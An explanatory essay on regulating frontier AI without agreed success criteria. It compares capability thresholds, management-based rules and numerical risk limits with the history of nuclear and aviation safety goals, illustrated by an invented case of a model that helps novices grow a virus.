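# Regulating frontier AI without agreed criteria for success

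## What a success criterion does and why frontier AI lacks one

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, summarize research or plan an experiment, although nobody built them for any one of those jobs. Legislators, AI companies and campaigners have proposed many rules for them, nearly all aimed at making AI "safe", "beneficial" or both. A success criterion is a stated test for whether a rule, or a whole regime of rules, has achieved its aim. Frontier AI has no agreed success criterion, which affects the rules that legislators write.

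Even the word "frontier" is hard to define. Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, a commentary for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) warned that there is no agreed way to tell whether a model belongs to the frontier, and that a category that keeps moving is a poor target for regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a threshold that catches only the largest developers today will in time catch small firms that may be unable to comply. US export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s. They defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed processing speed, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of definitions from the Institute for Law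 & AI. The survey calls this governance misspecification, which occurs when a legal term no longer matches what lawmakers meant it to cover.

### A regulator with a test report

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a regulator has a developer's test results and must decide whether to approve the release of a new model. In the tests, people without laboratory training completed 60% of the steps needed to grow a dangerous virus when they had the model's help, and 35% when they had only a search engine. The developer has since added filters that block 98% of harmful requests, and professional testers needed 40 hours to bypass them.

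These figures describe the model, but the regulator's decision concerns a world with the model in it, so somebody has to estimate the risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Analysts might, for example, estimate the chance of an outbreak that kills 1,000 people at 1 in 1,000 per year without the filters and 1 in 20,000 with them. The 1 in 20,000 is the residual risk, which remains after safeguards are in place. Multiplying it by the 1,000 deaths gives an expected toll of 0.05 deaths a year.

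The regulator still cannot answer because it lacks a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for deciding whether to allow a residual risk. Different criteria give different answers in this case. One such criterion is a risk threshold, a limit stated directly as a probability and severity of harm. If the law forbids more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, the answer is no, because the model's risk is five times the limit. Under the principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", the answer could be yes, provided that the risk is not intolerable and the developer can show that further safeguards would cost far more than the risk reduction is worth. The answer could also be yes under a test of marginal risk, if a rival's model already gives the same help.

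A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt, and it serves as a stand-in for risk. A rule might require filters on any model that helps novices complete more than 50% of the steps. The model in the invented case exceeds that level and has filters, so it passes, even though no one has estimated the chance of an outbreak. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), aviation and nuclear regulators state limits as probabilities, but frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds often leave out the threat landscape. For example, the invented model's 60% result would be the same whether the world had no would-be attackers or thousands.

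The word "safe" does not supply the missing rule either. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) give the dominant engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and add that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* applies the same definition to AI. A statute that requires "safe" models therefore still lacks an acceptance criterion. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible principle, and a regulator with the virus file could cite it to justify either decision.

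Without an agreed success criterion, developers tend to judge a system by whether it does what its makers intended. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) says this confuses meeting requirements with being safe, which engineers have long treated as separate. The filters in the example may work exactly as specified, and the model may still be dangerous because whoever wrote the specification overlooked a route to the virus.

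### Four disagreements

Disputes about AI safety may be about which harms count, how much risk to accept for which benefits, how to measure risk, or what long-run outcome to hope for. Evidence is much more relevant to some of these questions than to others.

There is no agreement on which harms AI safety should cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, whether the harm comes from bias, privacy violations and economic damage or from terrorism and runaway AI agents. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Davies and Birtwistle urged it to take an equally broad view, covering accidents and misuse but also poor labour practices in the supply chain and the concentration of economic power. At the summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether explicit deepfakes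 are "not existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* interprets her challenge as the question "safety for whom?"

Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024) argues for a narrow meaning of the term. It contends that the people who guard against nuclear accidents and bioweapons should not also check whether image generators reflect ethnic diversity, because combining the jobs draws both into toxic politics. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study replied in the same article that the term had always been broad and that others were now trying to narrow it.

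Neither side denies that discrimination is a harm. Semafor predicts that a broad remit will fail politically, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini predict that weighing all harms on their merits will prevent more of them. One could check both predictions, at least roughly, against how agencies with broad and narrow remits perform. But a regulator with one budget must also rank a small chance of mass death against a steady run of unfair hiring decisions, and evidence cannot settle that ranking. Fearnley and Habli trace how the meaning of "safety" has spread from injury, property damage and pollution to systemic injustice, existential risk and milder harms to wellbeing, but they decline to say whether this is progress.

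Even if everyone agreed to count only mass-casualty harms, the regulator would still have to weigh a 1 in 20,000 risk against the model's possible medical benefits. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend ordinary benefit-cost analysis for deciding which uses of AI call for regulation, with the status quo, in which human drivers crash and radiologists miss tumours, as the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues counter that cost-benefit analysis is ill-suited to safety-critical and highly uncertain settings because it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms poorly. Some developers, including Meta and Anthropic, still weigh benefits against risks.

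Better data can narrow the estimates on both sides of that scale, but how to weigh one side against the other is a value judgement, and so is whose agreement the regulator needs. An average over the whole population also hides the uneven harms that Davies and Birtwistle point out: deepfake pornography overwhelmingly hurts women, and bad working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly hurt low-income workers in the Global South.

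Disputes about measuring risk look more like ordinary science. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the public arguments of AI experts into premises and compares those of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects superintelligence to come gradually, so that engineers can improve its guardrails step by step, as they did with the turbojet. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. The study classes the root of their dispute as a forecast, which means that events could settle it, though perhaps too late to help. Ten years without a disaster would fit both views, since Yampolskiy's claim is about the long run, and only the disaster itself would prove him right. Policy writers call this problem the evidence dilemma.

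Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Most tests examine the model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that such tests capture reliability, whereas safety is a property of the whole system of people, institutions and software around a model. It calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) as stand-ins for normative criteria, a practice that critics call "safetywashing". For common harms, researchers could settle this by checking whether test scores predict incidents. A catastrophe that has never happened has no incidents to check against, so analysts have to rely on models of how it might unfold.

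Evidence helps least in deciding which long-run outcome to aim for. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) notes that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should specify both. Some researchers define it as acting in accordance with human values, others as pursuing the goals that the designers intended. A model that served its company perfectly would meet the second definition but might fail the first. The paper criticizes technical wording for hiding this disagreement. *Position* (2026) proposes making AI "planet-centered" instead of judging it only by human interests. The Institute for Law & AI lists fourteen ideals of desirable AI, including "friendly", "green", "provably-safe" and "rights-respecting", and leaves their comparison to future work. Research might show that some ideal is unattainable or that two of them conflict,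 but it could not settle which to pursue. The regulator with the virus file can probably manage without an answer, but a legislature that writes "beneficial" into a statute has to decide what the word means.

### Wicked problems and contested concepts

Two old ideas from outside AI may explain why such arguments do not end. The first is the "wicked problem", which the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 and described with ten properties. *Position* discusses several of these, including that a wicked problem has no stopping rule, that people find out what the problem is only by acting on it, that each case may differ from its apparent precedents in some way that matters, and that each can be traced to a deeper problem. A success criterion is a kind of stopping rule, so if AI safety is a wicked problem, the criterion may not exist.

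*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats AI safety as a wicked problem and quotes Rittel and Webber's remark that social problems are at best "re-solved—over and over again". *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) disagrees. It argues that city plumbing is not a wicked problem, because engineers understand it well enough to design a near-optimal system. Sufficiently precise versions of AI's hard problems are not wicked either, it argues, because their solutions could be tested, provided that people first separate questions of fact from questions of value.

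Both positions hold in the invented case, but for different questions. Whether the model helps novices grow this virus is a tame question, which a good trial can answer. Whether the model is safe to release is much closer to a wicked one. When the developer adds filters, attackers adapt, and the problem changes. One could also trace the danger to poor screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which no AI developer controls. And because the next model will have different abilities, last year's ruling may be a poor guide to its safety. *Position* treats wickedness as a matter of degree, which fits this case better than a yes-or-no classification.

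Wicked problems lack an *intrinsic* stopping rule, but people can still adopt one. Flying has no natural point at which it becomes safe, so regulators chose a numerical safety target and engineers design to it. Wickedness therefore explains why research cannot discover the acceptable level of risk, but it does not rule out a public body choosing one.

The other idea, the essentially contested concept, comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) illustrates it with an imaginary championship that has no scores or judges. The teams play something like skittles. One relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. An essentially contested concept, like "the champions" in this example, praises an achievement with several parts, which people can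 reasonably rank in different orders. The achievement can also change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. People who use the concept in rival ways know that they are rivals and have some grasp of one another's criteria.

"AI safety" meets these conditions fairly easily. It is a term of praise, it has many components, people rank the risks of catastrophe and discrimination differently, and new AI capabilities keep changing what safety requires. Nelson and Semafor clearly knew that they were disputing the term's meaning.

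Gallie anticipated the objection that the teams might be playing different games under one name, in which case their dispute would be a confusion and not a real contest. He answered that a contest is genuine if every team has developed its style by imitating a common exemplar whose play they all accept as the way the game should go. "AI safety" fits this condition less well, because accounts of the field's origins differ. *Mind the Gap!* traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as a threat to human existence. Fearnley and Habli cite scholars who trace it to systems engineering. Nelson traces it to academic work on algorithms and to the trust-and-safety teams of technology companies. The field may therefore have no shared exemplar, in which case a good part of the dispute over its scope is the kind of confusion Gallie described.

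*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) presents a more hopeful view of the term "AI safety". It distinguishes an abstract concept that people can share, such as justice, from their more detailed conceptions of it, and supports developing better conceptions of AI safety. For lawmaking, though, addressing separate risks is probably more useful than trying to improve the broad term. In *Breaking Down AI Safety*, Hung (2025) attributes stalled international talks partly to participants discussing AI safety in fundamentally different ways, and proposes separate tracks for separate risks alongside the broad meetings. A bill that names "catastrophic risk" and sets a number of deaths already separates one risk from the broader term.

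The terms left after the split, "acceptable" and "beneficial", are harder to settle because they express value judgments, which people dispute even when they agree on the harm and the facts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds the same problem with "artificial general intelligence", because whether a system counts depends on the definition, and more evidence about its abilities does not end the argument. Gallie's championship suggests how a law might proceed without agreement. At any moment, the team with the largest and loudest following is the "effective" champion, and the others concede this while denying that it plays best. A statutory definition of acceptable risk could have the same standing, binding even people who disagree with it.

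### Three designs of regulation

How much agreement a rule needs depends on its design. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule prescribes means, such as removing certain virology papers from the training data and installing a specified filter. A performance-based rule prescribes results, such as a limit on the yearly probability that the model causes an outbreak. A management-based rule prescribes planning, which requires the developer to look for hazards, write down how it will control them, monitor the controls and fix any that fail.

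According to Coglianese and Lazer, prescribing the means is viable when firms are similar and their technology is stable, because one good method then suits them all. Prescribing results is viable when officials can measure the results cheaply. The case for regulating the management process is strongest when firms differ and results are hard to measure, since firms know more about their own hazards than officials do.

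Prescribing results requires the most agreement, because somebody has to decide what to measure and what level to require. Prescribing means, such as a particular filter, lets lawmakers leave the goal implicit, but only after somebody has judged that the filter is good enough. To require a management process, government needs only "a general understanding of the social objectives", even if it cannot measure them well.

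In meat processing, for example, US rules from 1996 require each plant to identify the points in its process where contamination could enter or be removed, set its own limit for each point, check that the limit is met, and record what it did when it was not. After the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people, US regulators wrote similar rules for chemical hazards. A less demanding Massachusetts law requires firms to plan reductions in toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans.

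Coglianese and Crum think officials can reasonably test an AI braking system for cars like any other brake, since the task is narrow. A general-purpose model has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for uniform design standards or performance tests. Where harms are ill-defined or hidden, they write, the management process "may be the only practical option". They see this approach in the EU's AI Act, which requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems. The same act bans some uses outright. A ban requires agreement on what to prohibit, but its supporters don't have to decide how much risk from the prohibited uses is acceptable.

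Frontier AI differs from meat in ways that weaken the analogy. Coglianese and Lazer take the purpose of a regulation as given and ask only how to reach it. Everyone agrees that fewer food poisonings are better, and health officials can count them, so Coglianese and Crum can cite a fall in foodborne illness after the food rules came in. Frontier AI lacks that measurement and much of that agreement, and its worst harms are too rare to count. A developer that must plan for safety without an official acceptance criterion has to choose the goal as well as the means. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans for the public's benefit unless the regulator can make them take the public goal seriously. A regulator that has not stated the goal will find that hard to do.

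Management-based regulation still appeals to lawmakers because two legislators who would never agree on whether a risk of 1 in 20,000 is tolerable can both vote for a duty to assess the risk and publish the assessment. Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure as an elementary form of such regulation when its purpose is to make managers attend to the harm they might cause. Supporters of this approach have a serious case, because the companies hold the relevant knowledge and a process can adapt to a new model faster than a statute can. The drawback is in enforcement, since an inspector can readily establish that a developer has no plan but needs something to compare a plan with to establish that it is inadequate.

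### The open-problems review

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and listed the unresolved questions. They sorted these into three classes: questions on which researchers lack a scientific or technical consensus, questions that arise because frontier AI fits badly with established risk management, and questions where people broadly agree on what to do but fall short in doing it.

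In established practice, an organization states its safety goals at the outset, for example that no single failure may cause loss of life. The reviewers find this difficult for frontier AI because developers have many objectives that may conflict, including legal compliance, social benefit and commercial aims, and because a new capability can overturn objectives set a year earlier. Developers also need objectives before they can assess risks, but they learn what those objectives should be from the assessments. Standards bodies advise setting goals early and revising them continually, but this does not settle when a developer knows enough to set them.

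The reviewers' main complaint about criteria is that capability thresholds have become disconnected from harm, which makes it hard for developers to justify any particular safeguard or say how strong it should be. The thresholds also miss some risks entirely, such as threats to fundamental rights, which capability tests will not reveal.

A real version of the virus model would also carry some risk of fraud, manipulation and discriminatory decisions, which raises the question of how to add these risks up. Other industries sometimes let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another, under a principle called "globally at least equivalent". AI developers mostly judge each risk separately and don't state the total, and the reviewers find it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a model.

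A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a specific setting. Several governments, companies and researchers recommend using safety cases as a basis for release decisions. The reviewers doubt that they suit a technology whose hazards are numerous and poorly understood, and fear that they could create a false sense of safety. Safety cases also presuppose the missing success criterion. In the more ambitious proposals, the developer argues that the probability of catastrophe is below an acceptable level, which somebody must already have set.

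The review lists ten open problems in its parts on objectives, criteria, risk acceptance and deployment. The reviewers attribute six to a bad fit with established risk management, four to poor implementation, and none to a lack of scientific consensus. The implementation label seems too optimistic in places. It covers the question of how to write objectives that minimize harm to society, but the reviewers' own discussion of that question depends on whose values a model should follow, and there is little consensus on that to implement.

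The review also lists who should work on each problem. For tying acceptance criteria to actual harms, it lists developers' safety and policy teams, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public. It leaves regulators out of that group but includes them in the one for getting developers to apply criteria consistently. A footnote adds that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not the individual companies.

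## How nuclear and aviation regulators set numbers for acceptable risk

Advocates of a numerical limit on AI risk often look to nuclear power and aviation, whose regulators have stated acceptable risk as a probability for decades. In the American nuclear case, which is the best documented, regulators licensed reactors for more than twenty years without such figures, then spent seven years arguing over what they should be.

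### From "adequate protection" to a number

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but did not define it. Congress left the definition to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose regulatory work passed to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the mid-1970s. In the early years engineers had too little operating experience to calculate the odds of an accident, so they imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required enough barriers to protect the public even then. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, this approach never directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?", and nobody quantified the residual risk that regulators were accepting.

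In 1973 the commission's staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). But no one had a method for checking a plant against such a limit until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced probabilistic risk assessment. In this method, an analyst lists the events that could start an accident and multiplies the yearly frequency of each by the chance that the safeguards against it fail. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators fail one time in 100, and operators then fail to restore cooling one time in 50. The yearly probability that this sequence damages the core is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences gives the plant's yearly risk of core damage.

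Critics attacked the study for incomplete data, flawed calculations and unsound risk comparisons, and the NRC partly rejected it in 1979, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. That March, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown, and the study had identified weaknesses that led to it. The NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, judges that the accident had "negligible health effects" but substantially damaged the agency and the industry, according to E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate*. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to explain better what it considered safe enough.

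The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, offered the first full proposal in 1980. Each of its risk limits had an upper number, above which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower number to aim for. Using coal as one yardstick, the committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. It proposed that a nuclear plant with the same output should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two. It also wanted to count one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total of early deaths, so it applied an exponent of 1.2 to the number of early deaths in each accident. With that exponent, 1,000 early deaths in one accident would weigh about as much as 4,000 early deaths in separate accidents.

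Industry groups preferred looser limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum suggested that a plant could add up to 1 in 100,000 to its most exposed neighbour's yearly risk of death. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the risk people normally accept in daily life, and a far stricter target for designers. He also argued that owners have so much money at stake in a reactor that protecting it may require more safety than the public would demand.

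After two public workshops, a draft in 1982 and a two-year trial of a revised version, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its final policy on safety goals in August 1986. The policy has two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individuals. The second is that their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks in society. The Commission set two numerical objectives for judging whether these goals are met. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of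 the cancer risk from all other causes.

The 0.1% figure did not come from a calculation, and many in the industry thought 1% more appropriate. The commissioners defended 0.1% as low enough that people living nearby would have no special concern about the plant, but conceded that a higher risk would not necessarily be "significant". They also left out harms that their analysts could not measure well. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because, they said, there was no basis for measuring its risk. The final policy set no goal for contaminated land, although NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much contamination can matter to a society. The commissioners reconsidered the question after the 2011 Fukushima accident and decided only to update their guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

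### From background risk to core damage

The NRC puts the limit for prompt death at 5 in 10 million a year, which implies a background risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year of dying in some other accident:

0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million a year.

The cancer limit is calculated the same way, so a background risk of about 2 in 1,000 a year gives a limit of 1 in 500,000 a year. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, the prompt-death limit allows one such death among them every 2,000 years on average.

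No inspector could ever observe a rate that low, and calculating it for each plant would mean modelling what happens to the people nearby as well as to the reactor. The NRC therefore worked with events inside the plant. Its benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The containment building should fail in no more than one in ten such accidents, which gives 1 in 100,000 for a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before the neighbours can evacuate. To stay within the health limit, an average person living within a mile can then have at most a 5% chance of dying promptly if such a release happens:

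0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0000005.

For a fleet of 100 reactors, these benchmarks amount to one core-damage accident a century and one large early release every thousand years. The Atomic Industrial Forum had worked in the opposite direction, starting from how often the country could tolerate another Three Mile Island. It settled on once in several decades, which also led it to 1 in 10,000.

The NRC's 1986 policy proposed limiting the chance of a "large release" to 1 in a million per year but did not define the term. Staff tried for years to define it. In 1993 they reported that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the commissioners let them stop.

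### A yardstick for rules

NRC staff said in 2000 that the policy statement "was not a regulation". Plant owners complied with the law by following the ordinary rules, and the commissioners decided in 1990 that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The advisory committee instead wanted the NRC to check whether plants licensed under its regulations met the goals as a class, and to consider the regulations inadequate if the plants didn't.

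The NRC gradually began using the numbers in particular decisions. It can order an existing plant to go beyond adequate protection only if the upgrade would substantially increase safety at a justifiable cost. Guidelines from 1995 treat a reduction of 1 in 10,000 per year in core-damage frequency as clearly substantial. Under later guidance, the owner of a plant whose risk exceeds the benchmarks is expected to propose only licence changes that reduce the risk or leave it unchanged. No plant has been automatically closed for missing a goal.

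This caution made sense because a pass-or-fail limit would have been a poor fit for risk estimates that could change greatly when recalculated. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared the risk studies of two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. Watts Bar was originally estimated to be about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, but only twice as likely after some recalculation. The advisory committee admitted in 1987 that nobody could calculate risk precisely, but argued that the staff would still make more consistent decisions with the goals than without them.

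In March 2026 the NRC moved further from a single official number. Its new Part 53 rule, an optional licensing route for advanced reactors, lets applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets. The 1986 health objectives are one acceptable choice. Responding to public comments, the NRC (2026) said that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough", and that "core damage" may have no useful meaning for some designs, such as molten salt reactors. One commenter wanted the health objectives written into the rule to protect public health. Another complained that the process would be unpredictable for applicants without clear guidance on which measures are acceptable. Applicants don't have to show continuously that they are meeting their targets, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a note on the rule by the law firm K&L Gates.

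### One in a billion, and the British band

Under US aviation guidance from 1988, the probability of any failure condition that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The underlying regulation required only that such failures be "extremely improbable".

European guidance on the equivalent rule explains where the figure comes from. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators thought new designs should do no worse, which meant at most one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the allowance equally among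 these gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, a single failure condition exactly at the limit would cause an accident about once in 20 years. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, they would cause five accidents a year. The real record is much better, but a limit on each failure condition gives little information about the total accident rate without a count of the conditions.

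According to Koessler and colleagues, the British nuclear regulator sets two thresholds for a member of the public's yearly risk of death. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable". Among 10,000 people exposed to the risk, an average of one would die each year at the upper threshold and one each century at the lower.

### Three ways to decide, and where the numbers come from

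A plant inside the British band has to make its risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The owner may refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that goes back to a 1949 English court case about a miner's death. An ordinary cost-benefit test is less demanding. In 1983 the NRC adopted, for trial use, a value of $1,000 for each person-rem averted (a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed). An upgrade that cost $5 million and averted 2,000 person-rem would fail that test because its benefits would be worth only $2 million, but a regulator applying ALARP might still insist on it.

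A fixed limit is easier to check and treats every plant alike, but once a plant has met it, the owner has no reason to do more. Requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) gives owners a reason to keep improving safety as safeguards get cheaper, but it leads to an argument over each upgrade. The British band combines the two approaches. American regulators tried something similar with "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) removed the phrase from its safety goals in 1983. Part 53 does not use the term either, after the president ordered the NRC in 2025 to reconsider it.

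French railway engineers use a third approach, the "globally at least equivalent" principle, known as GAMAB from *globalement au moins aussi bon*. A new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Nobody has to name an acceptable level of risk, because the existing system sets it. The aviation figure similarly started from the accident record of older aircraft, and AI companies apply a related test when they measure marginal risk against rival models. However, GAMAB works only if there is a comparable system whose safety people already accept. The NRC rejects comparison as a way to establish that a reactor is safe, but it expects Part 53 to deliver safety comparable to that of existing plants.

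Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice among such criteria usually rests on an unstated ethical view. Fixed limits tend to reflect concern for total welfare, but a regulator can build other values into them. US oil and gas facilities, for example, face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

The older debate over "how safe is safe enough" was about whether regulators can infer what risks people accept from the risks that already exist. Starr argued in *Science* in 1969 that they can. He compared the death rates of various activities with their economic benefits and treated the pattern as society's revealed preferences. For the same benefit, people seemed to tolerate voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. They also seemed to accept more risk as the benefit rose.

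The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested Starr's conclusions in 1978 by asking people directly. They had 76 participants, recruited through the League of Women Voters, rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable. The participants thought most current risks were too high, and those risks had little relation to the benefits. But they were willing to accept more risk from more beneficial activities. Starr was therefore partly right about what people want, but accident statistics were a poor guide to it, because people may live with a risk they don't know about or can't avoid.

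This is a serious problem for GAMAB and for Starr's own upper bound of 1 in 10,000, since both assume that today's risks are acceptable. It matters less for the NRC's 0.1% rule, because someone who thinks roads and workplaces are far too dangerous can still agree that a plant that adds a thousandth to those dangers is not the main problem.

### Whether the analogy holds for AI

At the AI Action Summit, experts from the nuclear and aviation industries talked with AI developers and officials about how their industries compare with frontier AI. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some participants doubted the comparison because frontier AI is novel, constantly changing and general-purpose, with little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also novel when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

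The first reactor analysts had hardly any core-damage accidents to count, so they estimated the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. Their early estimates were poor. According to *Book Review*, a review of Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, nuclear safety gradually improved largely because people got better at quantifying risk. AI analysts could start the same way, by measuring how often attempts to bypass filters succeed or how often novices succeed at laboratory tasks.

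Early nuclear regulators also lacked a fully stable design to assess, because American utilities ordered reactors in many sizes and variants. But a reactor runs for decades once built, which gives analysts time to correct their estimates, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Part 53 suggests how much design changes matter, because the NRC's best-known benchmark no longer fit once reactor designs had changed enough.

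Nuclear regulators had a reasonably clear idea of failure from the beginning. They later had trouble with the term "large release", but they knew that the danger was escaping radiation. So in 1967 a British engineer, F. R. Farmer, could propose a limit based on the radioactive iodine that accidents released. A general-purpose model, by contrast, can do harm in many unrelated ways. Ziosi and colleagues add that its capabilities depend on how people prompt it and what tools they connect to it, so it is hard to define the boundaries of the system that might fail. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by choosing one failure, such as an attack that kills 1,000 people with a model's help, and leaving the other harms to other rules.

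Nuclear and aviation regulators could measure exposure in reactor-years and flight-hours from the start, but choosing a unit for AI is harder. A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion queries would allow a service that answers a billion queries a day to have one such failure a day on average. A limit per model per year would let a company double its allowance by releasing two models.

Copying the NRC's limit for individuals would create another problem, because the number of deaths it allows grows with the number of people exposed. For the thousand people living near a plant, a limit of 1 in 2 million a year allows 0.0005 expected deaths a year. A widely available AI model could put a whole country at risk, and for 340 million people the same limit allows 170. The invented virus model from the previous section would easily meet that limit with 0.05 expected deaths a year, even though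 it has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. A limit for AI would have to address the size of the disaster as well as the risk to each person, as the advisory committee tried to do in 1980. The NRC never adopted a numerical cap on total deaths.

Nuclear history therefore supports setting a provisional number before the data are good, provided that officials use it mainly to judge their rules and not to decide each case. It offers much less help with deliberate misuse, because attackers adapt, so their behavior is harder to estimate than the failure rate of a pump. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals and relied on separate security rules. An AI limit built the same way would exclude deliberate misuse, such as an attack using a virus.

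## Proposals to set a numerical risk limit for frontier AI

Several researchers have proposed a numerical risk limit for frontier AI, like those that nuclear and aviation regulators use. An opportunity for such a limit came in May 2024, when 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable". The companies were free to define those thresholds by level of risk or by a model's capabilities, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it.

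A month later, Koessler and colleagues argued for stating thresholds as risks. Such a threshold would, for example, forbid a company to raise by more than Y percentage points the likelihood that cybercriminals use its system to cause X amount of economic damage. They leave X and Y for regulators to set, and much of their paper is about the decisions someone has to make before those values can be chosen.

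### What the limit has to specify

A regulator setting a numerical limit would have to decide which harms it covers. A narrow category needs a stricter limit than a broad one, because it makes up a smaller part of the total risk. US rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI regulator could likewise set one limit for all deaths, or separate limits for deaths from biological attacks and from cyberattacks. It would also have to decide which causes count. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as an example, counting only harms that come directly from developing, deploying or using the model. That would include an attack by a criminal using the model, but not the loss of a worker's job to AI.

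The limit also needs a time period. A yearly limit fits the way companies plan, but a terrorist group might take several years to develop a biological weapon, and an estimate that covers only 12 months would miss the attack.

For a danger that existed before AI, such as hacking, the proposal would usually limit marginal risk, meaning the increase that the model causes. The increase has to be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But a company could measure the increase against a world without AI, its own last model or its rivals' upcoming models. If companies may count their rivals' future models, each can excuse a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless too. Developers already use a mixture of baselines, including human performance, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

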